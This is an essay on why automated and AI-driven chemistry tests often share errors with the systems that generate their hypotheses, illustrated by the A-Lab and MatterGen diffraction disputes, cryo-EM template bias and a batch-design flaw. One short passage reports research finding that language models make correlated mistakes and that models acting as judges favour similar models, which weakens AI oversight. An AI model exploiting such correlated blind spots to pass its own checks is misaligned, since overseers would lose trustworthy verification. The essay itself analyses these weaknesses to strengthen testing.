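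The factor of ten in Knight and Leveson's data comes from students working on a single problem, so it shouldn't be applied to chemistry, but the reasoning still holds there. If some false claims are unusually convincing, perhaps because they resemble many true ones, a generator and a test may both accept them even when the people who built them had no contact. Shared data, candidate answers, simulations, success criteria or batch design can further increase the overlap in their errors.

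### Common training data

A generator and the software that interprets its experiments may be trained on the same data. According to Chemistry World, Google DeepMind trained GNoME, a system that predicts stable crystals, on the Materials Project, a public database. The A-Lab's developers then used GNoME's computations and Materials Project data to test their robotic laboratory. The laboratory also relied on the published literature both to plan its experiments and to interpret them.

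Published records contain mistakes. *Chasing Molecules That Were Never There* (Nicolaou and Snyder, 2005) reports more than 300 published revisions to the structures of natural products since 1990. Suppose a generator learns a wrong structure from an old paper and proposes a way to make the compound. If the laboratory's software compares the product with the spectrum in that paper, a perfect match shows that the product is the substance measured in the paper, but not that the published structure is right. The software will then assign the product the same wrong structure that the generator learned.

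Language models raise the same concern on a larger scale, because they learn from much of the same text and are increasingly used both to propose hypotheses and to analyse the results. Molecule.one's chief executive told Buntz that the model that proposed the hypothesis in the TEMPO project also reanalysed the data. Using another company's model for the reanalysis might not solve the problem, because of the overlap in training text.

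In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

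In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A few questions on any large test have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two good models will both "fail" them. Other questions have one wrong option that is far more plausible than the rest. As models improve, questions like these probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

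The 60% is also not an estimate of *s* for a laboratory, because a model answering a multiple-choice question has only its training, while a model interpreting an experiment also has the data, and clear data can override a shared assumption. The danger is greater when the data are ambiguous, because the interpreting model then has to rely on its existing assumptions, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest a second model will often share.

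### A common list of candidate answers

Software that identifies a product generally compares the product's signal with the signals of candidates on a list and reports the best match. The confidence it reports is relative to the candidates on that list.

Suppose the list has three compounds, all equally likely beforehand. The first compound would produce the measured signal 2% of the time, and each of the others would produce it 0.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the software gives the first compound a 91% probability. Now suppose a fourth compound, equally likely beforehand but missing from the list, would produce that signal half the time. Including it lowers the first compound's probability to 4%. Someone who sees only the 91% cannot tell that all three listed compounds fit the data badly.

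The generator often supplies the list of compounds that the software looks for. It predicts a product, and the software then checks for that product, the starting materials and some known by-products. Or the generator and the software take their candidates from the same database. In either case the test does not meet the definition of an independent test, and it is weakest where the generator is most likely to be wrong. If a compound is missing from the database, the generator will fail to predict it and the software will fail to consider it.

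The mobile robots at the University of Liverpool have a partial safeguard because they combine two kinds of measurement. But Chemistry World reports that in one application, their software confirmed products by matching measured masses with theoretical predictions, and people still had to identify unexpected results. That division of labour makes sense, but an unexpected product with the predicted mass may never reach a person.

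Adding "none of these" to the list helps only if the software can assign it a probability, which requires an estimate of how signals from unlisted compounds would look. A simpler check is to report how well the best candidate fits in absolute terms, as well as how much better it fits than the others. In the example, a 2% fit should have prompted someone to look again.

### Common simplifications in simulation

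When a generator and a test use the same simulation, they share its simplifications. GNoME's developers told Chemistry World that the share of its candidate materials that were stable rose from about 10% early in the project to 80% by the end of training. They judged stability with density functional theory, the standard approximate method for calculating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. The same kind of calculation had produced the training data. The improvement is real and useful to anyone who would otherwise have to run those calculations, but it measures how well a neural network predicts their results. When the calculation is wrong, a prediction that repeats the error counts as correct.

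Testing in a physical laboratory removes only part of this dependence. An instrument's software needs a reference signal to identify a compound. When nobody has made the compound before, there is no sample to measure, so the reference usually comes from a simulation. If the simulation starts from the generator's predicted structure, the reference has the same simplifications as that structure.

A common simplification is to treat a crystal as a small block of atoms that repeats perfectly. Many real crystals have *compositional disorder*, in which different elements occupy the same kind of site at random. A generator that considers only ordered crystals cannot propose the disordered version, so a reference library built from its proposals will not contain it. If the two versions give similar signals, the software will report the ordered one. Critics made this a central complaint about the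 A-Lab's diffraction analysis.

The yields in the TEMPO project depended less heavily on a simulation. Errors in the calculated absorption strengths cancel when the same product is compared with and without TEMPO, but not when different products are compared. If the calculation gave half the true strength for some family of products, the software would double their estimated yields. A generator that ranked reactions by those yields would then rank this family too high, and the results from every further plate would seem to confirm the ranking. A chemist could discover the error by weighing the purified product, because weighing does not depend on the calculation.

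### A success criterion written around the prediction

Analysts sometimes use the predicted answer to process the data, then count the test as a success when the processed data resemble the prediction. The clearest example of how this can go wrong comes from cryo-electron microscopy.

In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. A strong beam would destroy the protein, so they use a weak one, and each image is mostly noise. Software shifts and rotates thousands of images until they line up, then averages them so that the noise cancels. It usually needs a *template*, a first guess at the protein's shape, to line them up.

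Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for developing the technique, described the danger in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* (2013). He drew on an earlier demonstration in which researchers aligned 1,000 images of pure noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them. The average was a blurred but recognisable portrait of him.

The cause is the same selection effect that exaggerates the best result of a screen. Suppose the software tries 100 placements of each noise image and scores how well each placement matches the portrait. The scores average zero, but the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The software keeps that placement, so every image contributes a few specks that happen to match Einstein's portrait. When the images are averaged, these specks add up while the rest of the noise cancels.

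We can roughly estimate how strong the effect can be by assuming that each image has 10,000 pixels and that the 100 scores are independent. The resemblance to the portrait stays at 2.5 units however many images are averaged, while the total remaining noise across all the pixels is √(10,000/*N*) units for *N* images. With 1,000 images, the noise is about 3.2 units and the average has a correlation of about 0.62 with the portrait. With 10,000 images, the noise falls to 1 unit and the correlation rises to 0.93, so collecting more data makes the false picture sharper.

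Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. If a second laboratory aligned its own 10,000 noise images to the same portrait, the two laboratories' averages would have a correlation of about 0.86. The laboratories would have used different data, and their agreement would come entirely from the template.

Henderson was writing about a dispute over the structure of the protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Mao and colleagues had published a detailed structure, and Henderson and two other specialists argued in separate articles that the images might contain little but noise aligned to a template. Mao and colleagues defended their structure. The electrons, microscope and frozen samples were all physical, but they could not settle the dispute because it was about what the software had done with the images.

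Pure noise is an extreme case. A poor template does little harm when the images contain a strong signal, because the alignment follows the signal. The template matters most when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers most want to use one.

A criterion that is too narrow can also lead a test to reject a discovery. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin*, an essay on automated science, describes a hypothetical system that redesigns the DNA of bacteria to make them produce more of some chemical. One design produces a powerful new antibiotic, which kills the bacteria. The analysis records a yield of 0%, and the algorithm discards the design and learns to avoid similar ones. The measurement is correct, but the analysis measured only yield, so it missed the antibiotic. Although the example is invented, it fairly describes how any screen that judges designs by a single number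 would behave.

### One design flaw repeated across a batch

An automated laboratory can run hundreds of reactions from one plan, using the same bottles, solvents and instructions. An error in anything the reactions share affects all of them, so they are not hundreds of independent tests.

Chemists who work by hand have the same problem. In 2003 Nicholas Leadbeater's group reported that a Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon atoms and normally needs palladium, worked repeatedly and with many starting materials without any added metal. Two years later, in *A Reassessment of the Transition-Metal Free Suzuki-Type Coupling Methodology*, Arvela, Leadbeater and colleagues traced the result to the commercial sodium carbonate used as the base. It contained palladium at levels down to about 50 parts per billion, enough to catalyse the reaction. The outcome claim was still correct, since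 the reaction does work with that base and no added metal, but the claim that it needs no palladium was false. Repeating the reaction with the same base would have supported the false claim every time.

In Molecule.one's Gemini project of autumn 2026, a shared flaw produced the opposite error and made a working idea look like a failure. According to *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, the project began on 2 October with a loose request for new ideas. People suggested, for example, that the system look for promising new reagents, and asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same vessel.

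Within three days the system had produced an idea and a detailed plan. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the finished reaction as starting from two common types of building block, primary amines and aldehydes. These join through a nitrogen atom, and a further step removes the nitrogen and leaves a bond between carbon atoms in its place. Chemists value such precise changes to a molecule's skeleton, and many drugs contain the resulting structure.

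On 12 October Maria planned the 384 experiments with different pairs of starting compounds, and chemists reviewed and adjusted the plan. The laboratory ran the experiments two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. Some promising intermediates had formed, but nearly all the runs contained the two incompatible ingredients.

According to Сизов, the team wrote that neither the people nor the AI had noticed the problem beforehand, and РБК-Україна reports the same in *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, citing Molecule.one. The chemists' review was supposed to be a separate check on the machine's plan, and they did change parts of it, but they missed the same problem. Their own experience may have made the combination look ordinary, or 384 planned reactions may have been too many to examine closely; the published accounts do not establish which.

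One of the 384 runs worked, and it lacked the troublesome ingredient. In the next set, with that ingredient replaced, 37 of 96 runs succeeded.

The shared-flaw formula also works for failures. Let *h* be the chance that the common design contains a flaw that stops every run, and *p* the chance that a run succeeds otherwise. If the idea is sound, then:

P(all *n* runs fail | the idea works) = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

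If *p* is 39%, the success rate of the second set, and the runs share no flaw, a sound idea would fail 20 times in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. Twenty failures would therefore nearly refute the idea, and 384 would leave almost no doubt. But if there is a 10% chance of a flaw in the common design, a sound idea has at least a 10% chance of failing every time, whether there are 20 runs or 384. Uniform failure then counts against the idea by a factor of at most ten, so someone who began with even odds should still give it a 9% chance.

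These numbers are rough, since the second set also changed other conditions, and nobody knows how often a plan of this kind contains such a flaw. Still, they show why one differently designed run could be worth more than hundreds of similar ones. Without that run, every run in the plan would have failed. The chemists might still have found the incompatibility, since they did so by examining the products, but they would have had less reason to think the idea worth rescuing.

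The researchers looked for a cause because the experiments had failed. Leadbeater's group's first coupling experiments succeeded, and the group took two years to publish the correction. People have even less occasion to check what successful experiments have in common when an automated laboratory passes the results straight back to the generator.

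## The A-Lab and MatterGen disputes: a diffraction test built around the prediction

The A-Lab in Berkeley feeds its results back to the software that plans its experiments. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. A 2026 correction cut the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to the lab's software. A similar dispute followed over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures. Both disputes depend on what powder X-ray diffraction can distinguish.

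### What a diffraction pattern shows

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, its *unit cell*, repeated in every direction, so its atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect from successive layers reinforce each other only when they arrive in step. Bragg's law gives the angles at which this happens:

wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so some always lie at the right angle for each set of layers. The instrument sweeps through the angles and records a peak at each one that satisfies the law. Chemists plot the peaks against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns.

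The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because electrons scatter X-rays and an atom with more electrons scatters them more strongly. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its components add together.

Chemists usually interpret a powder pattern by guessing a structure and improving the guess, a procedure called *Rietveld refinement*. They give the software a model structure for each compound they think is present. The software calculates the pattern that this mixture would produce and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern matches the data as closely as possible. It can change the dimensions of the unit cell, the positions of the atoms, the widths of the peaks and the amount of each compound, so the result includes an estimate of each compound's share of the sample.

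Refinement adjusts a starting model to fit the data as well as possible, but it doesn't test other compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that many structures can give the same powder pattern, so even an excellent fit does not guarantee that the model is right.

### Why atomic order can be hard to see

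Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock salt structure. Metal atoms occupy the corners of a cube and the centres of its faces, with oxygen atoms between them. The whole crystal has three face positions for every corner position. If a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, the formula is Mg3NiO4. In an ordered crystal with this formula, nickel occupies all the corners and magnesium all the faces. In a crystal with compositional disorder, each metal position has a 25% chance of holding nickel.

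Most of the two versions' peaks coincide because the atoms are in the same places. The versions differ in the layers parallel to a face of the cube. In the ordered crystal, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms alternate with layers that have only magnesium, and the pattern repeats every cube edge, about 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For the usual copper X-ray source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law puts the peak for this spacing at 21.1°.

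At that angle, X-rays from neighbouring layers are half a wavelength out of step, so they partly or fully cancel. The ordered crystal has two kinds of layer that scatter by different amounts, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains at 21.1°. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the X-rays cancel and there is no peak. The presence or absence of this peak is therefore evidence of whether the crystal is ordered.

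The intensity of such a peak is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the two elements' electron counts. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, a difference of 16, so the peak should be easy to see. Tin has 50 and antimony 51, a difference of only 1, so other things being equal, a peak from their ordering would be about 250 times weaker, and noise would probably hide it.

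Heat favours disorder, because there are far more random arrangements of atoms than ordered ones. For Mg3NiO4 at 1,000 °C, the textbook formula for ideal mixing gives the disordered version an energy advantage of about 31 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom. The ordered version would need an energy at least that much lower to be more stable at that temperature. Computed databases usually leave this advantage out, because they give energies for absolute zero. Their calculations also require a definite element at each position, so they cannot represent a site that is a quarter nickel.

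### How the A-Lab tested its predictions

The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. Szymanski and colleagues selected compounds that the database marked as theoretical, meaning they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of structures found by experiment. Each compound's computed energy also had to be within 10 meV per atom of that of the most stable combination of compounds with the same overall composition. The team then removed compounds containing impractical elements and those whose compositions appeared in a handbook or a large collection of published syntheses, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were predicted to survive in air, and the team chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain. All the targets were ordered crystals because the database contains only ordered crystals.

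Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an eight-minute diffraction scan.

The laboratory had no measured pattern to compare with the scan, so the team simulated one from the target's computed structure. They first corrected the size of the unit cell with machine learning, because the computed size tends to be slightly wrong.

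A neural network then identified the compounds in the sample. The team trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of ICSD compounds that shared its elements. They simulated 200 patterns for each compound, varying them to imitate strained crystals, impurities, poor crystallinity and grains with a preferred direction. To interpret a scan, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off. It took the most common answer and reported the share of versions that gave it as the confidence. All the versions had been trained on the same list of compounds, so none of them could identify a compound missing from it.

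Next, a second program refined a model made up of the compounds the network had identified. It chose which quantities to adjust to bring the calculated pattern closer to the measured one. If the target made up more than 50% of the sample by weight, the laboratory stopped working on it. If not, it tried another recipe. Once the recipes from the literature had failed, another program chose new ones using computed energies and the reactions seen so far.

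People intervened when the automated fit was poor. If they suspected disorder, they refined a version of the target in which similar elements shared sites. They counted a match to this version as a success if the composition and basic structure were unchanged.

The prediction supplied the test's reference pattern, a candidate on the network's list and a starting model for the refinement. When the ordered model failed, people modified the predicted structure to get a better fit. Some reliance on the prediction is unavoidable when nobody has made the compound before. But only the network compared the target with alternatives, and the refinement then improved the fit of whatever the network had selected.

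Leeman and colleagues warn against a "positive testing strategy", meaning a search only for evidence in favour of the hypothesis. That description fits the refinement well but is a little harsh for the network, whose options included known compounds.

The stopping rule created another opportunity for error, because the laboratory needed only one success per target. It tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six each. The real error rate is unknown, but if a failed synthesis had a 5% chance of looking like a success, independently each time, six failures would produce at least one false success 26% of the time.

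### The critics' re-analysis

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised doubts about the results on social media soon after they appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full re-analysis (Leeman et al.). It covers 43 compounds, which are the 41 reported successes and two more that people made by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's failed samples. By the A-Lab's own figures, seven of the 43 made up less than half of their samples, so the reported count of 41 included some that missed the 50% threshold. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 full successes that remained.

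| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support the claimed structure | 18 | KMn3O6, where the fit misses major peaks |
| The refined structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg3NiO4, refined as a disordered crystal |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi2NiO6, which has a known disordered form |
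| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MgTi4(PO4)6 |

The numbers add up to 53 because many compounds had more than one error. The exception was CaFe2P2O9, for which they list none.

Mg3NiO4 was one of the two compounds that needed manual regrinding and reheating. The Materials Project predicts the ordered version, which should have a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no such peak, which suggests the disordered version. The structure file the A-Lab team supplied with its refinement is also of the disordered version, so the team fitted the data with a different crystal structure from the one it set out to make.

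The size of the unit cell supports this reading. When two compounds mix freely in one crystal, the cell edge usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product had an edge of 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, which is close to the 25% of metal atoms that are nickel in Mg3NiO4. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab made a random mixture of the two oxides, one of a series that chemists have studied for years as catalysts. They add that another method might still produce the ordered version.

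Disorder can also change the height of a peak without removing it. Chemists reported a disordered form of Mg3MnNi3O8 in 1995. In that form, the peak at 18.4° should be 33% as high as the tallest peak, compared with 59% in the ordered form that the A-Lab claimed. The A-Lab's model greatly overestimated the measured height of this peak. It also accounted for almost none of a peak just above 30°, which the critics suggest belongs to a known compound of nickel, manganese and oxygen that had also formed in the sample.

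These two cases are fairly clear because magnesium and nickel scatter X-rays very differently. The A-Lab also claimed five oxides of lead and antimony, each with a third metal. The predicted structures have the antimony and the third metal in an ordered arrangement, but chemists had described all five compounds in the 1980s with those metals arranged at random. For the compound containing tin, the calculated patterns of the ordered and random versions are almost identical. A match with the predicted pattern therefore barely favors either version (the likelihood ratio is about 1), and the choice depends on what chemists already believed, which makes the known compound the better guess. Leeman and colleagues fitted the tin sample's pattern with the known compound and some leftover tin oxide.

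The critics recovered the A-Lab's data by tracing the published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. This limitation matters for samples where two mixtures fit about equally well, but much less for a missing peak or a substituted structure file that anyone can open.

### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could refine the data better than the A-Lab had. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, he said that the team wants better materials but is also interested in whether an AI can act like a scientist.

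Palgrave was less forgiving of the analysis, telling Chemistry World that it was at a "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved high-level publication but would suit molecules better than inorganic solids. She explained that changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas one metal can often replace another in a solid without altering the overall structure.

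For the 2026 correction, the A-Lab team refined all the diffraction patterns again by hand, and *Nature* had reviewers check the work. Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, from the reported successes because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. Of the other 40, they upheld 36 and classified four as inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. The original paper had already counted the remaining 17 targets as failures. The team also noted in the corrected paper that earlier publications had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy still describes the laboratory's output as 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets.

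The 36 upheld compounds are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues checked for errors. The critics' set includes the two compounds that people finished by hand and excludes those below 50% purity, while the corrected total includes only autonomous successes, whatever their purity. Subtracting 35 from the corrected total would therefore be wrong. The critics also judged the fits published in 2023, which the team has since redone.

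Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Both sides describe the Mg3NiO4 powder as a rock-salt crystal with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom and the two metals mixed at random, so more measurements of it wouldn't settle the dispute. The A-Lab team counts it as a success after manual treatment because it has the target's composition and basic structure, while the critics count it as a failure because it lacks the ordered arrangement of metals that would have made it a new compound.

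The same is true of novelty and purity. A compound can be absent from the software's training data and still be familiar to chemists, a distinction the correction draws. The 50% threshold makes sense for determining whether the program should try another recipe. Leeman and colleagues call it anomalous as a standard for reporting a new solid, because chemists usually can't separate the components of a solid mixture, which makes it hard to measure the composition of the new compound.

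Other disagreements are about what the samples contain. The A-Lab team maintains that for all 36 upheld compounds, the model fits satisfactorily only if it includes the target. Leeman and colleagues think known compounds explain many of the original patterns at least as well. For KMn3O6, they propose a known layered oxide that has a slightly different ratio of potassium to manganese and forms when potassium permanganate decomposes above 800 °C. If the two groups identify the same sample as different compounds, at least one group is wrong, and a better measurement could show which.

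The software's reliability is also still open to argument. Of the 40 successes, 36 were upheld, which suggests that 90% of the software's positive calls were right, and the four inconclusive ones may be right too. But this figure counts disordered versions as correct, and it comes from the team that built the laboratory, although reviewers checked it. The 18 poor fits that the critics reported do not directly contradict the figure, because a program can correctly name the main compound in a mixture and still describe the mixture badly.

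The correction does not address how the broad definition of success weakens the paper's evidence. Szymanski and colleagues still conclude from their success rate that calculations can effectively identify compounds that chemists can make, but those calculations were about ordered crystals. A disordered product confirms that the elements combine in roughly the predicted structure, which chemists often knew already. It doesn't test whether the predicted order is stable, so it is weak evidence that the generator can find unknown compounds.

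### A stiff oxide from MatterGen

MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and repeatedly refines the elements, their positions and the unit cell until it has a plausible crystal. Users can ask for a particular property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* by asking for crystals with a chosen *bulk modulus*, which measures resistance to compression from all sides. A material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa) shrinks by about 1% in volume under a pressure of 2 GPa.

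The team generated 8,192 structures for each of four target values. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content left 75, and experts chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, and the team identified the product as TaCr2O6, an oxide of tantalum and chromium that MatterGen had generated for the 200 GPa target. The team reported that the product was disordered, with the two metals sharing sites instead of occupying separate ones as in the generated structure.

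In the *Peer Review File* published with the MatterGen paper, a referee cited the critique of the A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues and objected that absence from a database was not enough to make a compound new. The team responded by adding about 117,700 disordered structures to its reference set and writing a matching program to recognise an ordered crystal as a version of a known disordered one. These changes satisfied the referee.

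The new check still missed a close match to a known compound. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, compared the product with a disordered oxide that contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported this oxide in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. The product and the oxide both have the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, and their unit cells differ by less than 0.1% in one dimension and 0.6% in the other. The published drawings look different only because one is rotated by 90°.

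Juelsholt, a chemist in Berlin, then refined the team's diffraction data, starting from the 1972 compound and letting the ratio of the metals vary. He found that 43% of the metal atoms in the product were tantalum. The predicted compound has 33% and the known one 50%, so the product is slightly closer to the known one. He also found that the sample was about 10% chromium oxide, while the team had estimated 2%.

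Juelsholt traces the difference to the MatterGen team's refinement, which modelled the atoms as not vibrating at all. Atoms in a crystal always vibrate, which lowers some diffraction peaks more than others. The ratio of the metals also affects peak heights, so leaving out the vibrations can distort the estimated composition. His fit is closer to the data, with a χ² (a measure of misfit, ideally near 1) of 1.5 instead of 3.6. But it needed a correction for the instrument that he had to guess, and he accepts that his composition may also be wrong.

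The prediction also shaped this test, because the team built its disordered model by taking the structure MatterGen had generated and letting the metals share sites in the predicted ratio. The team also tried eight alternatives from structures that calculations place among the most stable. These included the equal-parts oxide in a different crystal structure and a rutile with twice as much tantalum as chromium, but not the equal-parts rutile from 1972.

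Before publication, a referee asked about the charge balance of TaCr2O6. In oxides like these, tantalum normally has a charge of +5, chromium +3 and oxygen −2. These charges balance in the equal-parts oxide, TaCrO4, but TaCr2O6 balances only if half of its chromium is +4. The team replied that it had detected both +3 and +4 chromium, and the referee answered that +4 was not very common. Juelsholt's composition would need about a quarter of the chromium to be +4, so detecting some of it fits his account as well as the team's.

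Juelsholt's title claims that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which needs qualifying. The disordered compound from 1972 was in the reference set that the team used to check novelty. The training data contained three ordered approximations of it, each with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The composition TaCr2O6 appears to have been unreported, but chemists already knew that rutile oxides of the two metals form over a continuous range of compositions that includes it. Juelsholt argues that another composition in a known range is not a new material unless it has some special value.

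He suspects that the check failed because the same crystal can be described with different unit cells. The difference in composition may be a simpler explanation, since a program looking for another version of TaCr2O6 would be unlikely to return TaCrO4. A referee also pointed out that one of the three candidates the team failed to make, an oxide of chromium and molybdenum, had already been made under high pressure in 1978. The novelty check missed it because the ICSD did not list it.

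Apart from TaCr2O6 and some iron oxides that the MatterGen team had flagged as probably disordered, Juelsholt found no previously reported compounds among the published predictions, so this dispute does not show that MatterGen mostly repeats known compounds. He did not contact the team before publishing, although a preprint, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), was public by 5 January 2026. Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply. Its undated product page, *MatterGen*, describes the system as designing "novel crystal structures".

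### A confirmed property in a misidentified material

Calculations predicted a bulk modulus of 222 GPa for the generated structure. Zeni and colleagues pressed a diamond tip into the sample pellet at four places. The four results averaged 158 GPa, and the highest was 169 GPa. They took the highest as their best estimate because the pellet probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. The team reported that the bulk modulus was within 20% of the 200 GPa target.

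That claim depends on which measurement is used. The highest is 16% below the target, and the average is 21% below. Gaps in the pellet are a good reason to expect low measurements, but the highest of four is also likely to include an error that raised it. Even the highest is 24% below the calculated 222 GPa.

The measurement also relied on a calculation. Pressing a tip into a surface gives Young's modulus, which describes stiffness along one direction. The team converted it with the formula:

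bulk modulus = Young's modulus / [3 × (1 − 2ν)]

Here ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The team had not measured ν, so it used a computed value of 0.30, which converts a Young's modulus of about 202 GPa to a bulk modulus of 169 GPa. The same reading would give 135 GPa if ν were 0.25 and 225 GPa if it were 0.35. The prediction and its test shared an assumption because both used the same kind of calculation.

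Even so, the experiment supports a modest outcome claim, that this pellet is a fairly stiff oxide. It gives almost no support to the identity claim, because the predicted compound, its rearrangements and its known equal-parts relative should all pass the test. Juelsholt cites a bulk modulus of 181 GPa for the known compound, which is also within 20% of the target and closer to it than the team's best estimate. The team calculated 219 GPa for two other ordered versions of TaCr2O6, so the arrangement of the metals hardly matters either.

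Juelsholt also argues that MatterGen should have proposed the known compound because it is harder. This is his weakest point. The team asked for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, not for the hardest possible material, and its filters were supposed to discard known compounds. Bulk modulus is also not the same as hardness, and a difference of 12 GPa between two separately made samples, one of them probably full of gaps, may not show that either compound is harder to compress.

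Whether the misidentification matters depends on what someone does with the result. An engineer who needs a stiff oxide could follow the recipe and get the same pellet. A database that lists the product as TaCr2O6 would pass the mistake on to the next generator trained on it. Juelsholt found a similar entry in the Materials Project for a rutile with twice as much tantalum as chromium. The database lists it as experimentally verified, but earlier experiments indicate that the crystal has a distorted rutile structure at that composition.

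## How to make a test more independent

The A-Lab and MatterGen teams both fitted their data starting from the structure they hoped to find. A laboratory can reduce this kind of dependence but can seldom remove it, because a test can share assumptions with the generator in several ways.

| Axis | What the test may share with the generator | How to share less |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data or a reference library | Compare with measurements the generator never had |
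| Model family | The same AI model, or a close relative | Use a different kind of method, or a person |
| Instrument | A physical signal and its blind spots | Add an orthogonal measurement |
| Protocol | Bottles, recipes and settings | Change them, and run controls |
| Analysis | A starting structure, candidate list or pass rule | Fit rival answers, and withhold data |
| Institution | People, habits and a stake in the outcome | Have another laboratory repeat the work |

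A test can be independent in some respects but not others. The team took a new physical measurement by pressing a diamond tip into MatterGen's oxide, but converted the reading using a number from the same kind of calculation that had produced the prediction.

A second test helps even if its errors are only partly independent of the first test's. In the thousand-claim example, a flaw that let the same 3% of false claims through every time meant that only 58% of the claims that passed the same test twice were true. The result improves if the second test is a different one with an equally large flaw of its own. If half of the false claims that pass because of one flaw also pass because of the other, 73% of the claims that pass both tests are true. If only a tenth do, 90% are true, which is close to the 94% for fully independent errors.

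### Fitting rival answers to the same data

Changing only the analysis is usually the easiest remedy. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe diffraction software that tries many combinations of compounds instead of starting from one. Several of them, including Gerbrand Ceder, also worked on the A-Lab.

Given the elements in a sample, Dara collects the known crystals made of those elements. It discards duplicates, along with any crystal that calculations place more than 100 meV per atom above the most stable combination. It then scores each remaining candidate by comparing its calculated peaks with the measured ones:

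score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured intensity

Each term is a sum of peak intensities. A missing peak, which is in the data but not in the candidate's pattern, carries a small penalty because another compound in the mixture may have produced it. An extra peak, which is in the candidate's pattern but not in the data, carries five times the penalty because adding another compound cannot explain its absence. Ordered Mg3NiO4 would be penalized this way for its peak at 21.1°, which the A-Lab's sample lacked.

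Dara runs a Rietveld refinement on each high-scoring candidate, searches for compounds that could explain the remaining peaks, and refines each enlarged combination. It stops adding compounds when the next one would improve the fit by less than 2%, or when the combination already has five. It reports all the combinations in the best-fitting group, and lists together any compounds whose patterns are too similar to tell apart.

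Fei and colleagues first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. Dara identified all 20 from eight-minute scans and 18 from two-minute scans, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18 and 16. The researchers then ran 20 reactions in the A-Lab and counted the patterns in which the proposed compounds accounted for every peak. A human expert achieved this for 16 patterns, Dara for 15 and Jade for 7. The expert had used Dara's suggestions, which makes the near-tie weaker evidence. Also, nobody knew for certain what these reactions had made, and a set of compounds can account for every peak and still be wrong.

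For example, four combinations of compounds fitted the pattern of one sample made from six elements, with misfits between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main compounds, but the third, needed to account for a peak near 36.5°, could be silica or any of three kinds of cobalt-containing oxide. A program that reported only the best fit would have named one of these without showing that the others were possible.

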